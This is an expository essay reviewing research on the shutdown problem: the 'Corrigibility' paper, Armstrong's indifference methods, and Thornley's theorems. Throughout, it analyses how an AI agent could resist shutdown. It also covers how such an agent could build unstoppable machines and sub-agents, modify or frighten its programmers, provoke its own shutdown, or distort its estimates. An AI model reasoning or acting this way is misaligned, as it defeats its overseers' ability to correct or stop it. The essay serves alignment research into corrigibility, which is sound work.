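# Why utility indifference fails to solve the shutdown problem in "Corrigibility"

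## The shutdown problem and the idea of making an agent indifferent

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that its operators can switch off. Such an agent should stop when they tell it to, leave the switch alone, and do useful work the rest of the time. This is easy for a simple program, which a line of code can halt, but difficult for an agent that can reason about its own off switch and act on its conclusions. Utility indifference, which goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), is one of the oldest proposed solutions. It adjusts the agent's goal so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone shuts it down.

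The standard analysis is *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Corrigibility* lists the requirements for a good shutdown button, builds a version of indifference in a small formal model, and proves that this version does not meet all of them.

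### Why an agent would resist

The agents in question are expected-utility maximisers. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose the function counts paperclips. An agent that is still running next week will make more paperclips than one that has been switched off, so lowering the chance of shutdown raises the expected count, and the agent will do it unless that takes too many resources. The agent needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown; as Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, it resists only because it expects fewer paperclips otherwise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

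The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent that maximises U ranks futures by U, and a future in which the programmers have replaced U with another function usually ranks low, even if the agent understands that the new function is what they meant to write. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used "drives" to mean tendencies of this kind, which an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

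Hard-coding a shutdown routine would not be enough, because the agent would still be searching for ways to make more paperclips. If it can edit its own code, it will find that deleting the routine is one of those ways. The fix therefore has to go into the goal itself, so that after the button is pressed, the agent shuts down because doing so scores highest.

Researchers dispute how general the argument is. Soares and colleagues make it for "almost all" expected-utility maximisers, and Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has since proved related theorems for a wider class of agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences. Survival can serve one of these goals without serving the whole set, so anyone who claims that it serves the whole set has to defend some assumption about what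 the goals are and how much each one weighs. This seems right as an objection to forecasts about real AI systems, but it has less force against the problem that Soares and colleagues set themselves. They start from a goal that the programmers may have got wrong and ask for a button that works anyway, so a button that works only if the goal already includes enough deference to people is not much use to them.

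### What "corrigible" means

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair it, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it while it rewrites itself and builds new systems, so whatever it builds must be corrigible too. Corrigibility therefore requires much more than being easy to switch off, a narrower property that Thornley calls being "shutdownable".

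Soares and colleagues want to remove the agent's incentive to resist, not just block it. If programmers add a penalty for deception to the utility function, an agent that still stands to gain by misleading them will look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to run such a search, even if one is confident that it will find nothing. In their analogy, if a toaster burns the bread, nobody would fix it by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

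Soares and colleagues also doubt that making an agent uncertain about its goal would solve the problem. An agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and to learn what produces it, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more hopeful. In their model, a robot is unsure what its human wants and treats the human's attempt to switch it off as evidence. The robot gains by leaving the switch working, so long as the human chooses sensibly enough. The two positions are compatible because the robot in that model maximises the human's real utility by construction, whereas Soares and colleagues worry about programmers who got that part wrong when they specified how the agent should work out what to do.

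*Corrigibility* studies a shutdown button, although corrigibility is much wider, because shutting a system down is the crudest correction and still raises the questions of resistance, manipulation and uncorrectable successors. The paper says twice that this kind of button is not expected to be installed on a real machine. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens the model to the textbook exercise of a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth plane. Someone who cannot solve the exercise will do no better on a real slope. The MIRI researchers who wrote the supplement now rather regret the emphasis on shutdown. Their underlying question was how an agent could let one yes-or-no answer from people change its preferences without tampering with the answer, and they wish they had called it something like the "preference-learning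 problem".

### The three-step model

The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a1, from a finite list. Next, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent makes a single observation, o, which shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. For every possible a1, the agent assigns a probability to each observation. The agent can manipulate the chance of a press through its choice of a1, because some first actions, such as disabling the button or persuading the programmers not to press it, make a press less likely, and others make it more likely.

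A utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence of first action, observation and second action. The agent plans backwards, first finding the best second action for each combination of first action and observation. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given those second actions.

"Corrigibility" takes two utility functions as given. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down their own goals, and they should not trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues admit that assuming anyone could write U_S is unrealistic, because safe shutdown is hard to define, but they assume it anyway so they can focus on how to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function, U. They set five requirements for U, which they call desiderata.

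1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The fourth requirement is needed because an agent could shut down when told to while software it wrote earlier keeps running. The fifth rules out the trivial solution of an agent that never does anything.

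### Why a fixed shutdown reward fails

The natural first attempt is to score the outcome by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. In the simplest version, U_S assigns a fixed number, the shutdown reward, if the agent shuts down after a press, and a lower number if it does not. On its own, U_S encodes the same preferences whatever the size of the shutdown reward, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the agent's choices. The size matters a great deal when U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent can then compare futures with a press to futures without one.

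Suppose a normal run is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5. At a cost of 1 the agent can move that chance to 0.1 or to 0.9. The cost reduces only what a normal run is worth, because the shutdown reward depends on nothing except whether the agent shuts down. With a shutdown reward of 0, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and paying to avoid a press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. The agent pays. The other cases go the same way:

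| Shutdown reward | Leave the button alone | Pay 1 to avoid a press | Pay 1 to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes the top row. For any action that reduces normal utility and makes a press less likely, there is a threshold for the shutdown reward below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone. In the example, this threshold is 7.75. Theorem 2 covers actions that reduce normal utility and make a press more likely. The agent prefers such an action when the shutdown reward is above a threshold, which is 10.25 in the example.

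In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent from interfering with the button, but only because interfering lowers its utility by 1. If that loss falls to 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 10 alone. A very capable agent might lose very little by interfering. For this simple case, Soares and colleagues therefore set the reward equal to the most utility the agent could get without a press.

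Setting the reward too high may be the more alarming of the two errors. An agent that cannot reach its own button has to get the programmers to press it, and deliberately doing something harmful is a good way to do that. Some actions that change the odds of a press are benign. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make its sub-agents corrigible may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely. The theorems prove only that bad actions of this form raise the agent's expected utility when the reward is wrong. The argument also applies beyond shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the paper's results as consequences of expected-utility maximisation, and these two are, because a maximiser that can influence which of two unequally valuable branches it ends up in will steer towards the more valuable one.

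The main problem with a fixed reward is that the programmers have to choose it before the agent runs, but the right amount depends on what the agent will later expect from a normal run. "Corrigibility" gives the example of an agent that wins the lottery. Suppose the reward was correctly set at 10, and the win raises the value of a normal run to 100. Leaving the button alone is now worth 55, while giving up 1 to avoid a press is worth 90.1, so the agent will try to prevent a press. If things go badly instead and a normal run is worth only 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and giving up 1 to cause a press is worth 9.1, so the agent will try to cause one.

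### A reward that moves

The remedy is to let the payment after a press rise and fall with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's technique to the three-step model and define U as follows:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if there was no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if there was a press

The correction term f depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

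Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and the button is not then pressed. The other expectation is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes a1 and the button is then pressed.

After a press, the first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without one, so the agent loses nothing by the press and has no reason to prevent it. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects under U_S. Otherwise the agent would get that utility in addition to the first part and would have a reason to cause the press.

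Suppose U_S assigns 1 to a clean shutdown and a normal run is worth 10. The correction f is then 9, so the agent gets 1 + 9 = 10 after a press, the same as without one. If the agent's first action makes a normal run worth 100, f is 99; if it makes a normal run worth 2, f is 1. If interfering with the button lowers normal utility by 1, a normal run is worth 9 and f is 8, so the agent expects 9 with or without a press, compared with 10 if it leaves the button alone. Theorem 4 gives the general result that the agent will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. In a longer model, where the agent acts and observes many times, it needs a separate correction for every partial history, so a lottery win halfway through also changes the correction.

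One can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. Calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. But the first action is over by the time the agent chooses its second, so f(a1) adds the same constant to every available second action and does not change which is best. One can therefore work out the agent's response to a press from U_S alone, see how much shutdown utility it yields, and then calculate f.

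Theorem 3 follows from the same observation. An agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as an agent with U_S as its only goal would, because it receives the bonus, however large, whether or not it shuts down. The first desideratum therefore holds, provided that U_S ranks a safe shutdown above everything else the agent could do at that point.

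## The paper's case that indifference fails

Both failures follow from a short calculation, the one that proves Theorem 4. Take any first action a1. If no press follows, U is simply U_N, so the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a1]. If a press follows, the agent expects

E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)

= E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

= E[U_N | no press; a1].

The agent expects the same amount in both cases, so the chance of a press drops out of the average:

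E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The agent ranks its first actions by the right-hand side alone, so it will not take an action that lowers that quantity and otherwise only changes the chance of a press (Theorem 4). But a plain U_N maximiser would calculate exactly the same quantity if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. Soares and colleagues state this as Theorem 5, and add that the agent keeps maximising U_N if it observes no press.

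The agent estimates the chance of a button press accurately and could report it to the programmers if they asked, but it chooses as if that chance were zero. This helps with the fifth desideratum, because the agent carries on with its normal job, but it causes trouble for the others.

### Machines that nobody can stop

In the paper's first example, an agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, or leave that feature out and save a little time. Suppose the time saved is worth 0.01 under U_N, and U_S assigns −1000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running without the agent.

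| Machines | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable | 100 | −1000 | 100 − (−1000) = 1100 | −1000 + 1100 = **100** |
| Stoppable | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 − 0 = 99.99 | 0 + 99.99 = **99.99** |

The agent builds the unstoppable machines because it expects a utility of 100 from them and 99.99 from the stoppable ones, whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. The chance of a press therefore doesn't affect its choice. Theorem 6 shows more generally that the agent prefers whichever action scores higher under U_N, however small the margin and however much worse that action makes a shutdown.

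The problem comes from the minus sign in front of E[U_S | press; a1]. Each unit by which the agent lowers this expected shutdown utility raises the correction by one unit. Arbital credits this argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and draws from it the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". But the programmers can't delete the term, because without it the agent would want the button to be pressed.

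The uncorrected combination of U_N and U_S does better on this example. Without the correction, the agent would stand to lose 1000, so it would build stoppable machines whenever it put the chance of a press above about one in 100,000. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a computer scientist proposes the uncorrected combination because an agent that maximises it also wants its successors to change goals after a press. The correction removes the agent's stake in what happens after a press. This stops the agent from interfering with the button, but it also removes its reason to keep its sub-agents under control.

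A second reason disappears as well, since an indifferent agent gains nothing by reassuring the programmers with stoppable machines.

The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites itself. Theorem 3 guarantees shutdown after a press only for agents that still have the utility function U. If U_N is even slightly higher when the next version lacks the shutdown function, the agent will leave that function out. The fourth desideratum therefore matters, because an agent that violates it may not satisfy the first for long.

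### Managing the news

In the second example, the agent's single observation includes whether the button was pressed and how a coin landed. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press; arm] = 10, and the agent builds the arm.

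The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. But the correction then raises the agent's utility to what it expected from runs without a press, and with the arm in place, all of those runs are heads. If U_S assigns 1 to a clean shutdown, f is 9, and the agent gets 1 + 9 = 10 after tails. The agent would even give up 4 units of utility to have the arm, because a run with heads would still be worth 6, more than the 5 it expects without the arm.

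This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the agent still won't sacrifice utility merely to make a button press more or less likely. The arm changes which outcomes coincide with a press, which raises the expected value of the runs without one. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, meaning that the agent acts to change what it will learn as if that changed the facts.

A lottery gives an extreme example. Suppose a normal run is worth 10, a run with a losing ticket 9 and a run with the winning ticket 1,000, and the ticket has a one in a million chance of winning. A plain U_N maximiser doesn't buy the ticket, because it expects about 9.001 if it buys and 10 if it doesn't. An indifferent agent can buy the ticket and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If the button isn't pressed, the ticket must have won, so the agent values this plan at 1,000, even though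 it will almost certainly be shut down without having done anything. Yudkowsky calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive", since the agent behaves as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely events happen.

An agent that wastes its money and switches itself off is useless but fairly harmless. The reverse case, in which the agent tries to prevent a press, is worse. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the runs without a press are all tails, so the agent expects 0 and would pay almost 5 to have the arm removed. People can play the same role as the arm. If U_N is flawed, the outcomes it rates most highly may horrify the programmers, who will reach for the button when they see them. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent then has an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react this way. This violates the second desideratum in the very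 situation the button is meant for.

Even if the agent has no access to the button, it could get the programmers to press it after bad luck by committing in advance to do something destructive in those cases. This violates the third desideratum. (The paper's last paragraph on the arm calls the unlucky case "heads", but the argument needs "tails".)

Whether such threats benefit the agent depends on their timing. In the three-step model, the coin and the press arrive in one observation, and f does not depend on how the coin landed. In a longer model, with a new correction for every partial history, an agent that has already seen tails gets a correction based on tails, so it gains nothing by provoking a press then. It gains only if the press comes before the bad news enters its history. The agent would therefore need a device, another program or a person that learned of the bad luck first. A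 capable agent could probably arrange that, but this is a narrower danger than an agent that provokes a press every time it sees bad news.

### Why one failure looks easier to fix

Soares and colleagues think the second failure may be fixable. They compare it to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent considers how the coin landed in the runs where nobody presses the button. It could instead consider how the coin would have landed if nobody had pressed the button. A coin that landed tails would still have landed tails. The arm would then be worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent would not build it if doing so lost any utility at all.

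"Corrigibility" leaves the details to future work, and they are difficult. Arbital describes an attempt by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor in which the agent treats the button press as an outside intervention, cut off from its usual causes. The suspected flaw is that the agent may give little or no probability to the actual world, because it ignores real correlations between the button and everything else. For example, with the arm in place, it would take seriously a world in which the coin lands tails, the arm works and nobody has pressed the button.

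Even a perfect version of this fix would not change the result in the machinery example. That result doesn't depend on a correlation between the button press and anything else, so the counterfactual question has the same answer as the original one, and the unstoppable machines still score 0.01 higher.

Another rule on Arbital has the opposite result. The agent gives U_N without a press a fixed weight of 0.75 and U_S after a press a fixed weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. The rule has no correction and no minus sign, so the −1000 counts, and the agent prefers the stoppable machines by about 75 to −175. But it still manages the news. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent has an incentive to seize the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The two failures are therefore separate, and repairing one need not help with the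 other.

Soares and colleagues call the first failure "trickier" because two of their desiderata conflict. The fifth requires the agent to behave like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, and a true U_N maximiser would build the unstoppable machines to gain the extra 0.01. The fourth forbids building such machines. No formula can satisfy both if "otherwise maximise U_N" means matching a U_N maximiser exactly.

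Giving the fourth desideratum priority requires specifying how much effort the agent should devote to it. "At all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. The paper does not offer a better one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that meets the other four desiderata but still needs a separate extension for this one.

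### MIRI's later restatement

MIRI returned to the argument in 2025, in the supplement to its book, and Raemon (2025), who had worked on the supplement's website, reproduced it in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. The supplement presents the argument as an exchange with a computer scientist who suggests one repair after another. The scientist first proposes scaling the two utility functions until they are equally attractive, but learns that the next setback will upset the balance. The scientist then proposes another idea, which proves equivalent to building an AI that thinks nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has an incentive to terrify its users whenever it suffers a setback.

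This restates Theorem 5 and the second failure in plain words, except that the AI would have to arrange the terror in advance, for the reason given above. MIRI also weakens the claim in a footnote, saying that it has seen this problem in some of the clever ideas but has not shown that every idea must have it. The exchange does not mention the machinery problem, which is the harder of the two according to the 2015 paper. MIRI also reports that it held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, but MIRI also says that the field has received very little effort compared with fields such as string theory.

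MIRI draws a much broader conclusion, that being easy to correct conflicts with the deep structure of planning. Some readers of Raemon's post rejected the starting point, expected-utility theory. One called it a dead end for this purpose because neither people nor language models fit its axioms and because it ignores the computation that decisions require. Another replied that it is still the best available theory of rational agents, and that nobody discards Newton's predictions because his theory has gaps. A third answered that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, but nobody knows this for expected-utility theory. The sceptics have the stronger argument about predicting real systems, but their objection does not refute the theorems, and Soares and colleagues had already suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation.

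### Thornley's theorems

Thornley tests how much of the difficulty remains under weaker assumptions. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and whose choice affects only the chance of a press. The theorem requires six conditions rather than a utility function. Most are mild, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it thinks at least one step ahead. The two more important conditions here are Option Set Independence, which means that the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else it could choose, and that the agent has no objection to interfering with the button as such. Any agent that meets all six conditions and prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one.

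Thorstad objects that the agent in this theorem has not received a request to shut down. Such a request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about human preferences will not be neutral between complying and interfering. Thornley had already argued against relying on a trained aversion to interference, because nobody could be confident that it was broad and strong enough to stop an agent from hiding its behaviour, making threats or building a decoy button.

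An agent could escape the first theorem by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem limits how often that can happen. It assumes Completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers those with more facts. Short and long runs can each yield 0 to 5 facts, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. This limits indifference to at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to interfere.

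The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. On Thornley's assumptions, an agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the next step. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

These results are more general than Theorems 1 and 2 of "Corrigibility", but they do not cover the indifference formula because, as Thornley notes, agents with a correction term violate Option Set Independence. If the best available run without a press is worth 10, the correction makes a shutdown worth 10. If an option worth 100 is added, the same shutdown becomes worth 100. The agent's preference between that shutdown and a run worth 50 therefore depends on its other options. For such agents, the case that indifference fails still rests on the arguments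 about the machinery and the coin.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and proves that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata across a certain class of environments. But in those environments the agent can permanently replace its own rewards with a higher constant. An agent that maximises its future rewards has an incentive to do this, whereas the agents in "Corrigibility" judge the future by their current utility function.

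Thornley would give up Completeness. Indifference is fragile, because adding one fact to the longer run is enough to break a tie. A preferential gap is more robust, because the agent prefers neither run and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one of them. No utility function can represent such a gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same condition by starting from the behaviour people want. An agent that turns down every chance to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed reveals incomplete preferences.

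*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) sets out the resulting proposal, in which the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It then has no reason to give up anything for a longer or shorter run, and needs no correction term to keep two quantities in balance. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, their agents learned to choose almost evenly between lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

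Thorstad argues that a neutral agent forgoes too much. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while the neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because an agent that prolongs its run whenever doing so brings more reward is the kind that resists shutdown. But prolonging a run is often just part of doing good work, and a rule based only on length cannot distinguish that from resisting shutdown.

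## Armstrong's own versions and the bad bets they allow

The formula in "Corrigibility" compares runs in which someone presses the button with runs in which nobody does. The agent can influence which group a run falls into, which is why the arm benefits it. Armstrong's original proposal makes a different comparison. His 2010 report describes a hypothetical AI that nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. An AI that meant to turn on people would normally have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard first. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, it would probably skip that step and leave the guard with a working detonator, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

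The programmers can't give the explosion the same utility as a successful revolt, because they don't know how much utility the AI assigns to a revolt. If they did, they would set that utility to zero or minus infinity instead. Armstrong therefore makes the explosion depend on a chance event and equalises utility across that event's two outcomes.

### A signal that almost always gets through

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies the idea to an off button. The button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, and at some point a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. This signal event almost never blocks anything, so in practice the button works, but the agent's utility function treats the two outcomes as equally good. Armstrong's short note *Indifference utility functions* gives the rule in a compact form. In the notation used so far,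 it is:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button or the event blocks the signal

U = U_S + C if someone presses and the signal gets through

C = E[U_N | press, signal blocked] − E[U_S | press, signal gets through]

In Armstrong's version, after a press the agent gets what it would have expected if the button had been pressed but the signal blocked, whereas "Corrigibility" gives it what it would have expected if the button had not been pressed.

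This change removes the gain from the arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, every press follows tails, so a run in which the button is pressed but the signal is blocked is worth 0. The agent therefore gets 0 after tails, and its expected value with the arm is 5, the same as from watching the coin. The change also removes the gain from the lottery device, which presses the button only if the ticket has lost. After a press, the agent gets only what a losing run is worth, so it does better not to buy a ticket.

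The result holds for more than coins and lotteries. If the signal event is independent of everything else, a blocked signal is no evidence of how the coin landed, so the agent acts on the true odds for everything except the signal event. The 2010 report builds in this independence by comparing only worlds with the same history up to the event.

The signal event also avoids a division by zero. If an agent makes a press certain, a run without a press has probability zero, so the expected utility given no press is undefined. With a signal event, there is always some chance that the signal is blocked, so the agent has a case to compare with. In his 2010 report, Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. If the event only looked random to the programmers, the AI might work out the result in advance and face the same division by zero.

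Armstrong presents indifference as an alternative to deceiving the agent. Others had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its button. Armstrong objects that "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have dangerous, unpredictable effects. Indifference changes only the agent's values. The programmers have to define one event on a wire but don't need to understand the rest of the utility function.

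### Betting on a blocked signal

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", accepted that this version seems immune to the lottery device if the agent cannot influence the signal event. If it can, the device works again. The agent makes sure that someone presses the button, and it rigs the wire to block the signal only if its ticket wins. A run in which someone presses the button but the signal is blocked is then a winning run, worth 1,000.

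Fallenstein's main objection applies even if nobody can tamper with the wire. Consider what the agent expects after a press. If the event blocks the signal, it gets U_N. If the signal gets through, the two U_S terms cancel and leave the same expected U_N. Therefore:

E[U | press; a1] = E[U_N | press, signal blocked; a1]

When the agent considers a plan that includes a button press, it evaluates the plan as if the signal were certain to fail, even though it knows the real chance of this is tiny (one in 10^100 in Fallenstein's example).

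Suppose the agent's utility is the money it owns, and it owns 10. It offers a businessperson a bet and promises to press its own shutdown button. If the signal gets through, the businessperson receives the agent's 10. If the event blocks the signal, the agent receives 100. The businessperson accepts because they are almost certain to win. The agent counts only the case where the signal is blocked, so it values the bet at 110, compared with 10 for doing nothing. It presses the button, loses its 10 and shuts down.

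The deal looks good to the agent only if it presses the button. Without a press, it uses the true odds of the signal event and would see that the bet is ruinous. The bet therefore gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown, which the third desideratum forbids. The size of the payout hardly matters, since the agent would stake the same 10 to win a cent. The agent can also make bad bets without a businessperson. For example, it might spend its whole budget preparing for the hours after a failed shutdown.

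Armstrong doesn't discuss this bet in the 2015 paper, but he accepts its premise. He writes that an AI with such a utility function behaves as if it thought the signal could not get through. The difference between changing values and changing beliefs therefore affects what the agent knows and can report, but not what it does. He also grants that the agent has no reason to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so indifference needs "more active measures" alongside it. His remaining claim, that it can be very valuable for an AI to have no motive to remove a key vulnerability, is modest and seems right.

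The 2015 paper also extends the method from shutdown to any change of goal, and proves that the agent pursues its current goal as if that goal would last. Suppose the agent can add 5 to its current utility today or 6 next week, but its goal will change tomorrow. It waits for the 6 and so never adds anything. It would also give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, though he admits it may be undesirable.

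The agent still builds the unstoppable machines for the same reason: they score slightly higher under U_N both when the button isn't pressed and when the signal is blocked. According to a footnote, the agent might also not preserve the infrastructure for updating its values, or might create sub-agents that lack it. Armstrong suggests that a small tweak may solve these problems but doesn't supply one. In his 2010 report, it seemed evident to him that an indifferent AI would normally rewrite itself into another indifferent AI, but he already warned that this was not automatically true.

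### Two attempts to repair the payment

A world in which people press the button and nothing happens is a strange basis for calculating the agent's compensatory utility. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* that people in that world would try again, look for another way to shut the AI down, or panic because something so improbable had happened. He prefers to make the agent indifferent between worlds in which people choose utility function u and worlds in which they choose v. But comparing those worlds directly brings back the problem of the lottery device.

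Armstrong's proposed solution, stratified indifference, starts from a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent judges its actual plan by the utility people would have chosen if it had taken the default. In his example, people would choose u or v with equal probability. The agent holds a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it can raise the chosen utility to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. Leaving people alone therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.

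The agent could instead force people to choose u if and only if the ticket wins. Under ordinary compensation, this trick would be worth 1, because u is always worth 1 when people choose it. Under stratified indifference, the cases in which people would have chosen v still count towards v, even if the agent forces them to choose u. The trick is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent leaves people alone.

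The drawback is that the agent obeys a hypothetical choice. In the comments, Jessica Taylor described an agent that shuts down only if people would have shut it down had it done nothing. It treats a real button press only as evidence about what sort of people they are, and sometimes ignores it. Armstrong confirmed that this was what he meant. His proposal therefore stops the lottery trick but violates the first desideratum, which makes it unacceptable as an off switch.

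*Double Corrigibility*, another of Armstrong's posts, finds a weakness in the compensation. The agent calculates the compensation from its own estimates, and it may be able to change how it makes them. Suppose a normal run is worth 10 and a clean shutdown 1, so the compensation is 9. If the agent rewires itself to estimate a normal run at 12, the compensation rises to 11, and a button press now gives it 12 in total. It therefore has a reason both to distort its estimates and to get someone to press the button. It won't distort them too much, because it will need them later.

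Armstrong's remedy is a second compensation. Whenever the agent changes how it makes estimates, it gains or loses an amount that cancels the change's expected effect on all its future compensation, as judged by its old estimates. The agent can still improve its estimates for other reasons. But the remedy removes only the gains the agent can foresee, and it requires the agent to predict sensibly how a rewired version of itself would make estimates.

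### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, classify these methods by purpose. Event-dependent rewards let an event determine what the agent pursues without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the event. Effective disbelief makes the agent act as if an event could never happen. A seamless transition switches the agent from one goal to another without changing how it behaves before the switch.

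Their example is a robot at the door of a concert venue. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and appearance correctly shows whether a guest is old enough two-thirds of the time. The robot can give a guest a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which loses it 1 point. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the guest, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point for it. The robot later works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for going by appearance.

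In one solution, the policy counterfactual, the robot ignores the real wristband and considers whether the guest would have one if the robot always asked for ID. The robot cannot influence the answer, which depends only on the guest's age, so it serves people it believes are old enough. But Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that this is no use if people want actual control over the agent. Stratified indifference has the same drawback.

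Another solution, the causal counterfactual, has the robot decide whom to serve based on the real wristband. The robot's earnings at the bar depend only on guests whom a human has checked. It gains by serving those with valid ID and loses by serving those without it. It cannot influence who gets checked or how old they are, so it gains nothing from extra wristbands. A wristband rules out the possibility that a human checked the guest and found no valid ID, so the robot serves anyone with a wristband.

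This method would be hard to apply to a shutdown button. Each outcome needs a substitute event whose probability is no higher than the lowest the agent could give that outcome. The human checks guarantee some correct wristbands whatever the robot does. But if an agent has any sure way to prevent a press, the lowest probability of a press is zero, and the reward for shutting down disappears. The method therefore works only if the agent is already unable to rule out a press.

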